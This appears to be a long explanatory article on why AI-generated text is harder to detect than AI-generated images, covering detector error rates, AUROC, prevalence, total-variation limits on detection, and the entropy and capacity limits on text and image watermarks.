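# Why AI-generated text is harder to detect than AI-generated images

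## What a detector does and how its errors are counted

AI-content detection means judging from a finished text or picture whether a generative model produced it. Teachers and newsrooms want to do this for essays and photographs respectively. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has also required companies that provide generative systems to mark their output and make it detectable. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the public dispute that began days later, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a hidden mark in all the text its new models write.

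AI-generated text is usually harder to detect than AI-generated images, though not as consistently as people tend to assume. Good detectors now catch unedited AI-generated text very reliably, and image detectors also have serious failures. Much of the difference comes from how text and image generators work.

### How generators produce text and images

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its fixed vocabulary, given the text so far. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", chosen by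 the random draw, but it will almost never be "sugary". After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the random draw makes no difference. Entropy measures how much choice a step offers, in bits. It is one bit when two tokens are equally likely and zero when the next token is certain.

The finished text keeps the tokens the model sampled but not the probabilities or random numbers used to choose them. Copying the words into an email also leaves behind any file they came in, so anyone examining a pasted paragraph can use only the words and their order.

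Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with a grid of random numbers, called noise. A neural network repeatedly estimates which part of the grid is noise and removes some of it. The user's prompt steers these estimates towards the requested picture. Many systems do this on a small compressed grid and use a second network, the decoder, to expand the result into pixels. Some newer generators predict the picture piece by piece, as a language model predicts tokens, and then decode the pieces.

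Because a network computes every pixel, it can leave faint regularities anywhere in the picture. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels also holds more than three million colour values, and most of them could shift slightly without a viewer noticing. A company that wants to hide a signal in an image can do so in several ways. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists image schemes that shape the starting noise, adjust the decoder or pass the picture through a separate network, while every text scheme it lists works on the choice of tokens.

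### Four sources of evidence

Evidence that content is AI-generated comes from unintended traces, watermarks, signed metadata or a provider's stored outputs. These sources differ most in who must act before the evidence exists.

Unintended traces appear without anyone adding them. Machine prose tends towards predictable wording and favourite constructions, and generated pictures can carry the pixel regularities just described. A trace-based detector is usually a classifier trained on human and machine examples or, for text, a score of how predictable each token is to another language model. Its weakness is that developers train generators to produce output statistically indistinguishable from human work. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) points out that this kind of detection depends on imperfections in that training, which puts the detector's maker and the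 generator's maker at odds. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for complying with the AI Act, treats the method as too immature to meet the law's requirements and leaves it optional. But trace-based detectors are the only option for content that carries no mark, as *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes of images.

A text can carry a watermark only if the provider adds one. To do this, the provider uses a secret key in place of the random number that would normally determine each token drawn. A detector with the same key then tests whether the tokens match the key more often than they would by chance. Because the designers know the pattern they added, they can calculate how often unmarked text would match it by accident. Susser and colleagues consider such guarantees difficult to give for trace-based detectors. According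 to *TextSeal2* (2026), Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all now watermark text.

Checking a watermark usually requires the provider's help, as adding it did, because the key is secret. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector open to selected parties, with wider access planned. A text without a watermark may still be machine-written, because nobody can add the mark to open-source models already in circulation, as *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) observes. Anthropic acknowledges that its mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, so a watermarked text may be largely human.

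Signed metadata requires more parties to cooperate than the other methods do. The generator attaches a cryptographically signed note of the file's origin, and the signature exposes any later tampering. The main standard is C2PA, which is run by an industry coalition and known to the public as Content Credentials. The provider has to sign the note, and every program and website that later handles the file has to keep it, but social media platforms routinely strip it on upload. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) emphasizes that even an intact note records a file's history and does not establish that a picture shows a real event.

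A detector can rarely use metadata on plain text. The European Commission's Code acknowledges that free-form text, such as text in a chat window or on a web page, cannot carry metadata, so it calls for one layer of marking there and two for images. Text in a PDF or Word file can carry metadata, but the metadata is not copied with the words.

The remaining source is a provider's stored outputs. A retrieval detector compares a suspect text with them, so the provider has to keep them and let others search them, and users have to accept the storage. *Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2025) describes a search for similar meaning, which might find a text even after rewording. For images, the European Commission's Code suggests fingerprints, short descriptions of each picture that still match after modest changes. The Code treats all such records as a supplement that cannot satisfy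 the law alone, and it requires companies that keep them to let users control what is stored and for how long.

### What happened to the output afterwards

How well a detector works depends heavily on what has happened to the text or image since it was generated, and three cases need to be considered separately. The output may be unaltered. Someone may have changed it during ordinary use, by compressing an image for a website or by correcting or translating a paragraph. Or someone may have changed it to avoid detection.

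The European Commission's Code makes nearly the same distinctions. It asks companies to measure accuracy on unaltered content, then after "typical processing operations", then against malicious removal, regeneration and copying of marks. Regeneration means passing an image through a generative model so that it looks the same but has new pixels. Copying marks allows forgery, in which someone puts a watermark on human work so that a detector labels it AI-made.

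The same operation can be an ordinary change or an attempt at evasion, depending only on intention. The Code lists paraphrasing and translation cycles as typical processing, alongside cropping, mirroring and rotation. That is a fair description of what people do, but it is rather misleading about the damage. Cropping a picture leaves the remaining pixels more or less unchanged, while paraphrasing replaces the words, which contain all the evidence in a plain text. A writer who asks a model to smooth a clumsy paragraph may damage that evidence as much as a student trying to fool a detector. Regeneration does comparable damage to an image and is probably rarer in innocent use, though AI upscaling and retouching are making it more common.

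Ordinary use of language models also makes it unclear which texts count as "AI-written". Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines one writer who accepts only grammar corrections from a model, another who takes an outline from it and writes every sentence, and a third who rebuilds a machine draft paragraph by paragraph. Different rules could reasonably call different ones of these "AI-written", so a detector's accuracy means little unless the rule is stated. The choice of rule also affects measured error rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, when only their "AI" label counts as a detection. GPTZero's rate on essays rises about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts also count and the required confidence is lower.

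### Counting the errors

A detector typically gives each item a score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-made items that it catches. A stricter threshold lowers both, so a TPR can be interpreted only alongside the FPR at the same threshold. Researchers commonly report the TPR at an FPR of 1%. They keep the FPR low because a false positive can lead to an accusation against a person.

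The FPR is easier to measure than the TPR. It requires items that are certainly human-made, which old archives supply. The admissions study, for example, used essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. The same study could not estimate how many AI essays went undetected, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. Most TPR figures therefore come from texts that researchers generated themselves, and they may not hold for another model or genre. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), Fast-DetectGPT at 1% FPR caught 94.67% of stories by the small open model Llama3-8B and 2% of news texts by OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat.

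Many papers instead lead with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from strict to lax. AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random AI item above a random human item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) gives every false positive rate (FPR) the same weight, including rates that no school or newspaper would tolerate. The part of the curve below 1% FPR is one hundredth of its width, so a detector that catches nothing there can still reach an AUROC of 0.99. Suppose that 5% of human essays are so formulaic that they score higher than every AI essay, and that all other human essays score lower than every AI essay. A random AI essay then outscores a random human one 95 times in 100, so the AUROC is 0.95. But to hold false positives to 1%, the threshold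 has to sit above most of the formulaic essays. It is then also above every AI essay, so the detector catches none of them.

Real detectors show milder versions of this. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) had four open language models rewrite 1,800 human texts. Fast-DetectGPT distinguished the rewrites from the originals with an AUROC of 0.874 but caught only 30.8% of the rewrites at 1% FPR. The two measures can also rank detectors in opposite orders. On text that the models wrote from scratch, Fast-DetectGPT had a higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.990 against 0.983) but a lower TPR at 1% FPR (91.2% against 93.5%). *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted AUROC in which an FPR of 5% counts half as much as an FPR of zero.

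A detector can also have a high AUROC but a badly placed threshold, which is easier to fix. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports that error counts varied widely at the default threshold of 0.5, and that one detector had an AUROC of 0.995 on unfamiliar material. That detector ranked the texts almost perfectly, so a better threshold would have worked well. Another detector in the study had an AUROC of 0.806 and many false positives. No threshold would have helped it much, because its scores for human and machine texts overlapped.

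### Why the share of AI items matters

The chance that a particular flag is right depends on the detector's TPR and FPR and on prevalence, the share of the collection that is AI-made. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, a detector with a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1% flags 90 of the 100 AI essays and 9 of the 900 human ones. So 9 of its 99 flags, or 1 in 11, are wrong.

Now let only 1% of the 1,000 essays be AI-written. The detector flags 9 of the 10 AI essays and about 10 of the 990 human ones, and slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. The detector is the same. In general, with prevalence p,

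share of flags that are wrong = FPR × (1 − p) ÷ [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)].

At low prevalence, the result of this formula depends mostly on the FPR. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% in the second example would bring the share of false flags back down to about 1 in 10, whereas raising the TPR to 100% would leave nearly half of the flags false. A low TPR also raises the share of false flags. If the 100 AI essays in the first example were model rewrites of human drafts, and the detector caught 30.8% of them as Fast-DetectGPT did, more than 1 flag in 5 would be false.

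The percentage a detector displays can be misread. Schnell describes an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" and takes it to mean a 98% chance that a student cheated. The figure might instead be a rescaled score or an estimate of the share of sentences that look machine-made. Even a properly calibrated probability depends on an assumed share of AI-written texts, so a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts will overstate the chance of AI use in a class where few students use AI.

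Errors are counted the same way for photographs and essays, so text and image detection can be compared at the same low FPR in each of the three cases. For unaltered output, text is only slightly harder to detect than images when the passage is long and the model can word it in many ways. The gap widens when the text is short or the model has little choice of words. The European Commission's Code exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking but has no such exemption for small images, and Nemecek and colleagues found watermark detection on computer code close to chance. The gap is largest in ordinary use, because everyday rewording and translation replace the tokens that hold the evidence, while everyday compression and cropping leave much of a picture's signal in place. When somebody sets out to remove the evidence, both media can lose it, and the comparison depends on how much effort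 removal takes and how much of the original survives.

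## The mathematical limit on any detector

Better engineering can remove detection errors that come from weak detectors, but not those that come from the text itself. If a student and a language model could both have written the same paragraph, nobody can tell from the words alone which of them did. How often this happens limits how accurate any detector can be.

### How far apart two sources are

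Schnell imagines two lotteries over all possible essays. The human lottery gives each essay the probability that a person would write it, and the AI lottery gives each the probability that a model would. If a detector has the exact probabilities from both, and human and AI essays are equally common, its best strategy is to choose the source more likely to have produced the essay. It will still be wrong whenever the essay came from the less likely source.

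Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case those of human and AI text. It equals half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between that text's two probabilities. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. Suppose only three sentences were possible, and people wrote them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while a model wrote them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The differences would be 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so TV would be 0.2.

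The best possible detector has an average error of ½ × (1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and model text. In this small example the error is 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. An error of zero requires a TV of 1, which means the model could never produce a text that a person might also write, and that is implausible for ordinary prose.

TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. In the three-sentence example, the difference is largest for the set containing only the third sentence, which the model writes 40% of the time and people write 20% of the time.

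### From distance to AUROC

A detector with a fixed threshold picks out a set of texts, namely the ones it flags. Its TPR and FPR are the probabilities that the AI source and the human source give to that set. No set has a gap wider than TV, so

TPR − FPR ≤ TV.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this inequality into a limit on AUROC. The curve of TPR against FPR sits inside a square with sides of length 1. By the inequality, it cannot rise above the line TPR = FPR + TV, which starts at height TV on the left edge and reaches the top of the square where FPR equals 1 − TV. The line cuts off a triangle in the top left corner that no detector can enter. The two short sides of the triangle each have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. AUROC is the area under the curve and can cover at most the rest of the square:

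AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

The AUROC column makes detection look more reliable than it is. At a TV of 0.5, the AUROC can be at most 0.875, but a school that requires a 1% FPR would miss at least 49% of the AI essays. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% of AI texts at a 1% FPR requires a TV of at least 0.89.

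Even the best detector may not reach the theorem's upper bound on AUROC. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any human distribution, there is some machine distribution for which a detector reaches the bound. For other pairs of distributions, the best detector achieves the largest possible gap between TPR and FPR at only one threshold, and its AUROC can be as low as (1 + TV)/2. At a TV of 0.1, the best AUROC is therefore between 0.55 and 0.595.

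Processing a text first, such as by translating it, counting its adjectives or computing its perplexity, cannot raise the best achievable detection. The processing step and the detector that follows it together form a detector for the original text, so they are subject to the same limit. Statisticians call this result the data-processing inequality.

The inequality assumes that human and AI items go through the same processing. A website that compresses every upload meets this condition, so compression there cannot improve the best achievable detection of AI images. Paraphrasing often does not meet it, because people may rewrite only the AI texts. This changes one of the two distributions and can raise or lower TV. A paraphraser with a strong style of its own could make AI text easier to detect, although the paraphrasers that Sadasivan and colleagues tested made it much harder.

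### Collecting more evidence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but object to applying it to one short text at a time. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If all of them come from the same source, small differences between human and AI writing add up, so the TV is larger for whole collections than for single posts.

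Their proof works by counting. Suppose that the TV for a single post is δ. Then there is some set of posts that the machine produces with a probability δ higher than a human does. Collect n independent posts, count how many belong to this set, and call the account a machine if the count is above the midpoint between the two expected values. A human's count lands above the midpoint, or a machine's below it, with a probability of at most exp(−nδ²/2) each. The TV for the whole collection is therefore at least 1 − 2·exp(−nδ²/2), which approaches 1 as n grows, however small δ is. To reach an AUROC of ε, the proof gives

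n ≥ (1/δ²) × ln(2/(1 − ε)).

Halving δ quadruples the number of posts. For an AUROC of 0.95, the formula gives about 370 posts when δ is 0.1 and about 37,000 when δ is 0.01. Chakraborty and colleagues assume here that the best detector always reaches the theorem's ceiling. Without that assumption, the number that guarantees an AUROC of 0.95 at δ = 0.1 rises to about 600.

They illustrate the effect at a TV of 0.1, where a single sample gives an AUROC of at most about 0.6 and the ceiling climbs towards 1 as samples accumulate. Suppose, for example, that machine and human posts differ only in how often they use a certain phrase, which appears in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human ones. One post provides almost no evidence. Counting the phrase gives an AUROC of about 0.78 with 30 posts, 0.92 with 100 and 0.999 with 500. The TPR at 1% FPR rises more slowly, to roughly 11%, 38% and 98%, so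 an investigator with 100 posts per account would still miss most of the bots.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two independent passages from the same source instead of one. Existing detectors improved from around 50% to 90% as the passages grew longer. The researchers also estimated TV from word sequences and found that the best possible AUROC rose from 58% for single words to 97% for sequences of six. This last result is less convincing because, with only 500 passages per dataset, most six-word sequences appear just once, so two sets of human texts would also look very different by this measure.

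The disagreement is mainly about whether the samples are independent. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that sentences in one document depend on each other, that a teacher cannot ask a student for many essays on the same assignment, and that a person may edit some of a bot's posts. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that detection remains possible, but needs more text as the dependence gets stronger.

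Schnell takes a position between the two. Extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, because the detector could ignore it. But its error may not fall to zero if the two sources stop differing in the added text. For example, a long quotation that any writer would have copied word for word makes an essay longer without adding evidence. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) uses the TV of a text's smaller units to derive an upper limit on AUROC, which rises with the text's length. If a text has n independent units, each with a TV of δ, the TV of the whole text is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For 100 independent sentences with a TV of 0.001 each, that limit is about 0.095.

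The case that longer texts are easier to detect is strongest when the tester has access to the suspected model. *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests* (2025) compares how improbable a text is under a given model with how improbable that model's own output should be on average. The paper proves that the rates of false positives and false negatives then shrink exponentially as the text gets longer.

### The argument from training

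Nothing so far implies that TV is small, or that it is getting smaller. The best-known argument that it must shrink starts from how developers train language models. In the first and longest stage, called pretraining, the model reads human text and tries to predict each next token. Developers adjust it to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is its average surprise at the token that actually came next. The loss has two parts:

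cross-entropy loss = entropy of human writing + KL divergence.

The entropy is the unpredictability of human writing itself, which training cannot change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra surprise caused by errors in the model's probabilities, and it is zero only if the model imitates human writing perfectly. A model with a lower loss therefore has a lower KL divergence from the human text it learned from. Researchers usually measure both quantities in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

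*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) showed that, at a fixed false positive rate and with independent tokens, the share of machine texts that the best detector misses falls roughly as exp(−n × KL), where n is the number of tokens and KL is the per-token KL divergence between human and machine text. Detection improves with length, but more slowly for a better model. If the KL divergence is halved, the detector needs about twice as many tokens to perform equally well.

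Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the same quantity into a cap on TV:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

KL here is the total for the whole text, which is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Suppose a model is off by 0.001 nats per token. Over 500 tokens the total is 0.5 nats, so TV is at most √0.25, or 0.5. By the table above, no detector could then have an AUROC above 0.875 or catch more than 51% of such texts at a 1% FPR. The bound on TV rises with length and reaches 1 at 2,000 tokens. TV can never exceed 1, so from that length on the inequality places no limit on detectors, though they may still fail.

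Silva (2026), in *AI Learned to Write Like You. Detection Is Mathematically Impossible*, makes the strongest claim based on this limit. Silva argues that training lowers KL divergence, which limits total variation distance and therefore how well any detector can perform. Better models thus push every detector towards random guessing unless the provider helps, for example by adding a watermark. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) similarly calls detection a "transient phenomenon" that will last only until models come close enough to human writing.

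Silva adds that KL falls as a power of the model's parameter count, with published exponents between 0.07 and 0.34. By Pinsker's inequality, halving the cap on TV would take a model about 60 times larger if the exponent is 0.34 and about 400 million times larger if it is 0.07.

Silva also replies to the idea of collecting more texts, noting that KL divergences add up across n independent texts, so Pinsker's cap on TV grows only with the square root of n. This is compatible with the result of Chakraborty and colleagues, because in both cases the number of texts needed grows rapidly as the difference per text shrinks. In practice, an investigator might gather 37,000 posts from a large network of bots, but no student will hand in that many essays.

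### Whether better models must become undetectable

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on a premise about actual models. Silva's formal paper states openly that detection becomes impossible *when* the model's output converges to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues also state as an assumption that TV shrinks, and they tested it in two ways. They first trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could compute TV exactly, and found that larger networks had a lower TV. They then compared the output of the four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the kind of web text it was trained on. To make the estimate manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and looked only at which group each token belonged to. TV again fell as the models grew.

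This is fairly weak evidence about current systems. By the data-processing inequality, replacing tokens with five group labels can hide differences but cannot create them. The estimates are therefore too low by an unknown amount, and they could fall even if the true TV did not. GPT-2 is also a purely pretrained model, while people now mostly use chat models, which receive further training.

That further training has a different goal, typically to make the model produce the kind of answers that human raters or other models prefer when they compare several. People may prefer answers that are clearer, more polite and better organised than most human writing, and nothing in this stage rewards the model for matching how often people use each word. Its KL divergence from human writing can therefore rise as it becomes more useful. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly argue that a model helping people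 with moderate English skills could write better than they do, which would make its text different from theirs and so detectable. The blogger Goedecke attributes a model's voice to the data it learned from, and finds AI-written replies on Twitter easy to spot even though a person could in principle have written any of them.

Working detectors can provide better evidence, because a detector's TPR − FPR is a lower bound on TV. In Perrone and Romano's tests, Binoculars caught 93.5% of the texts that four open models wrote from scratch, at a 1% FPR. The TV between those texts and the human ones was therefore at least about 0.925, which is far from convergence. For the same models' rewrites of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.874 implies a TV of at least about 0.5, because the theorem rules out an AUROC that high at any smaller TV.

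Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, gives the same kind of estimate from accuracy. On equal numbers of human and AI texts, TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. Garland warns that a detector's failure is much weaker evidence about TV. Fast-DetectGPT's 2% TPR on GPT-5-Chat's news texts might mean that TV is small, or that the detector missed a difference that another one would find.

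Pretraining loss is the sum of the model's KL divergence from human writing and the entropy of human writing, which nobody knows exactly. A falling loss therefore shows that a pretrained model is getting closer to human text, but not how far it still has to go.

Treating human text as one distribution is a simplification. Schnell notes that a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild in an exam write from different distributions, and that a model's distribution changes with its version, its prompt and any later revision. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, add that researchers usually test only part of what models can produce. The theorem holds for any two distributions, so a TV value means little unless both are specified. A model could be far from the average writer and close to one particular writer. Garland argues that this variety among people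 limits detectors even if models never improve.

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) shows that the closer a model is to a single human source, the less editing it takes to make the model's text indistinguishable from that source's. Suppose the model never gives any token more than 1.25 times the probability that the human source gives it. The human source's distribution is then a mixture of 80% model output and 20% something else. Randomly replacing 20% of the model's tokens, on average, with suitable alternatives would therefore reproduce the human source exactly, and no test could tell the two apart. With a factor of 2, half of the tokens would need to be replaced.

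Models can therefore improve without becoming undetectable, but a developer could aim for undetectability. Sadasivan and colleagues consider this case when they describe an adversary who trains a model to mimic a particular group of people. Developers of ordinary chat models want helpful answers, so there is little reason to expect their models' writing to converge with human writing just because the models become more capable. The measurements above show that this has not happened, at least for some open models writing from scratch.

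### Changing what the detector can see

The limit depends on how far apart the human and AI distributions are and on what the detector observes, and providers can change both. A watermark changes the AI distribution, and Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the total variation distance between watermarked and human text can then be close to 1 for a detector that has the key. Signed metadata gives the detector more to observe, as Schnell notes.

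Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a related objection to the theorem. Computers draw tokens using pseudorandom numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called a seed. Once the seed is fixed, a model can give only one answer to a given prompt, and a person would almost never write exactly that answer. The true TV is then nearly 1, and the theorem allows almost perfect detection. Sadasivan and colleagues respond that no detector without the seed could exploit this in a reasonable amount of computing time, so the limit holds in practice with a negligible correction.

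### The same limit for images

Sadasivan and colleagues wrote their theorem about text, but the proof uses no property of language. It needs only a set of possible items, two probability distributions over them and a detector that flags some of the items, so it applies equally to photographs and generated images. Varshney and colleagues took inspiration from Varshney's earlier work on the limits of detecting fake images and video made by generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator.

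If AI-generated images and text have the same total variation distance (TV) from their human-made counterparts, the same upper limit on detector performance applies to both. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain why one medium is harder to detect than the other. The difference must come from how large TV is in each medium and how it changes when people edit or share the content.

The limit may differ between text and images partly because images contain more data. Suppose that a generator's output diverges from human work by an average of one millionth of a nat per token or colour value. For a 500-token text, Pinsker's inequality caps the total variation distance at about 0.016, so no detector could do much better than guessing. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which has about three million colour values, the total divergence is about 3 nats. The cap then exceeds 1 and places no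 limit on detection. This example assumes equal divergence per token and per colour value. Neighbouring pixels are also so similar that much of an image can be predicted from the rest, so three million colour values offer far fewer than three million separate chances for a difference to appear.

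## How much room a text and an image leave for a signal

A watermark needs places where the generator could have produced something else. If a language model has only one sensible next token, the secret key doesn't affect the choice, and the token is the same with or without a watermark. An image generator sets hundreds of thousands of colour values and can change most of them slightly without a viewer noticing. This difference explains much of why AI-generated text is harder to detect than AI-generated images.

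### How much choice a text contains

Shannon made the first good estimate of the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by having people guess text one letter at a time, trying again after each mistake. In one passage, the first guess was right for 79 of 102 letters and spaces. From the number of guesses people needed when they knew the preceding 100 letters, Shannon estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. It would be almost 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely.

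Language models give a similar figure. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports that a model's average surprisal on English text is 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits. A token covers three or four characters, so this is about one bit per character.

A chat model's own writing usually contains much less choice than that. The 3.7 bits measure how hard human writing is for a model to predict, whereas a watermark can only choose among tokens that the model itself might pick. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured this choice in Llama 2 and Llama 3, two families of open models from Meta, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. It reports a "branching factor", the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy as the model's output. Assistant training cut it by a factor of two to five, or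 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, which leaves only 0.26 bits. The branching factor also tended to shrink as the answer went on, so doubling the length less than doubles the total entropy. The true values are somewhat higher because the measurements left out the least likely tokens at each step.

A model also has more choice at some points in a text than at others. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that, in the reasoning that models write before an answer, most tokens have low entropy and a minority have high entropy. The preceding text nearly determines word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas.

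### Why entropy limits the false positive rate

A detector's secret key determines which texts it flags. A person could write any text, so to keep the false positive rate at α for every possible writer, the detector can flag each text under at most a fraction α of the keys.

Now take a text x that the model writes with probability P(x). The chance that the model writes x and the detector catches it cannot exceed P(x). It cannot exceed α either, because only that share of the keys flags x. Adding up over all texts gives

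TPR ≤ sum over all texts of min(P(x), α).

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, prove this limit for watermarks that leave the model's output distribution unchanged, and show that some schemes reach it. If the model chooses among 2^H equally likely texts, its entropy is H bits and the limit becomes

TPR ≤ α × 2^H.

The FPR can fall as far as 2^−H at no cost. Below that, the TPR falls in proportion.

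Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" or "no", each half the time. The answer has one bit of entropy, so at a false positive rate of 1%, a watermark detector can catch at most 2% of the answers. Ten such choices produce 1,024 possible texts, and at a false positive rate of one in a million, a detector can catch at most about 0.1% of them. Catching every text at that rate takes about 20 bits of entropy, because 20 such choices produce slightly more than a million possible texts.

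The rule is exact only when the texts are equally likely. A model that answers "Paris" 99% of the time and otherwise writes a long essay could have more than 20 bits of entropy on average, but at a false positive rate of one in a million, a detector would catch the watermark in barely more than 1% of its answers.

A provider can get past the limit by letting the watermark distort the model's writing, but He and colleagues show that the gain is small. If the distorted distribution has a total variation distance of 0.05 from the original, the share of texts the detector misses falls by at most five percentage points.

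### How many bits a text can carry

Some watermarks carry a message, such as the model's version or the user's identity, as well as showing that a text is machine-made. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* that in long texts the message can have at most as many bits per token as the text has entropy per token, again if the watermark does not change the output distribution. Text with one bit of entropy per token can therefore carry at most one bit of the message per token.

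A watermark needs entropy both to carry a message and to keep false positives rare. If the allowed false-positive rate is α and there are T possible messages, each message gets only α/T. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (Huang, Tian and Narayanan, 2026) presents two schemes that reach the resulting limit exactly. At one false positive in a million, adding a ten-bit message, enough to tell 1,024 model versions apart, raises the entropy needed from 20 bits to 30.

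Identifying which user generated a text takes more tokens than detecting a watermark. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* that the number of tokens needed to identify one of N users grows as log N divided by the entropy per token. Identifying one of a billion users takes about 30 bits, and limiting the chance of accusing an innocent person to one in a million adds another 20. That requires about 50 tokens at one bit of entropy per token, or about 190 at 0.26 bits. Their method requires unedited text, and they leave open what happens after edits.

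In these results the output distribution stays the same on average over all keys. *SimpleMark* (2026) proves that a watermark that kept it the same under each individual key could carry no signal. In the yes-or-no model, for example, a key can leave evidence only by influencing which answer comes out, and then the odds under that key are no longer even.

Real detectors also have less information than the entropy limit assumes. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a detector that has the key but not the model's probabilities. In its example, every step is an even choice between two tokens picked at random from a large vocabulary. The entropy is one bit per token, but a watermark can carry only about 0.28 bits per token, because the detector sees the token the model chose but not the one it rejected. For instance, if the key puts the whole vocabulary in a secret order and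 the generator always takes the higher of its two options, the detector can observe only that the chosen tokens tend to rank high.

Even so, detection is not hard on ordinary unedited text. Gilani and colleagues tested three open models and found nearly perfect detection at a 1% FPR from 150 tokens onward. Their 0.28-bit figure assumes a model that writes one token at a time, so the watermark cannot look ahead. *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Guo, Kann and colleagues, 2026) derives a separate limit for diffusion language models, which work on a block of tokens at once and so let the watermark plan ahead.

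### How much an image can hide

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Slightly different values can produce pictures that look the same, and a watermark's key can be used to select among them, much as it can be used to select among acceptable wordings of a text.

Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, counted the versions of an image that stay close to the original. They measured closeness by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared change in the values falls. At 42 decibels, a quality typical of current watermarks, a value changes by about two levels out of 255. They then hid a message in a solid grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels by shifting each value by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. A choice among five shifts encodes 2.32 bits,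 so the picture's 196,608 values held 456,509 bits. By the same arithmetic, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels would hold about 1.8 million bits.

A useful watermark also has to survive changes to the image, which leaves much less room for it. For a 256 by 256 picture at the same quality, Petrov and colleagues calculate that at least 26,000 bits would survive a simplified form of JPEG compression, about 15,000 would survive rotation, and 904 would survive the most severe crop they considered. They describe these figures as very conservative. Existing systems carry a few hundred bits at most, and the best model they trained carries 1,024.

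Existing systems seem to fall short of the calculated capacity mostly because of how they are engineered. When researchers retrained a leading watermarking model on a single grey picture, and the message didn't have to survive any damage to it, the model failed to hide 1,024 bits, while a much simpler network hid 2,048. In a test on undamaged pictures, without training for robustness, *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) likewise found that making the message 256 times as long lowered image quality by only three decibels, which means the changes to the picture were about 1.4 times as large.

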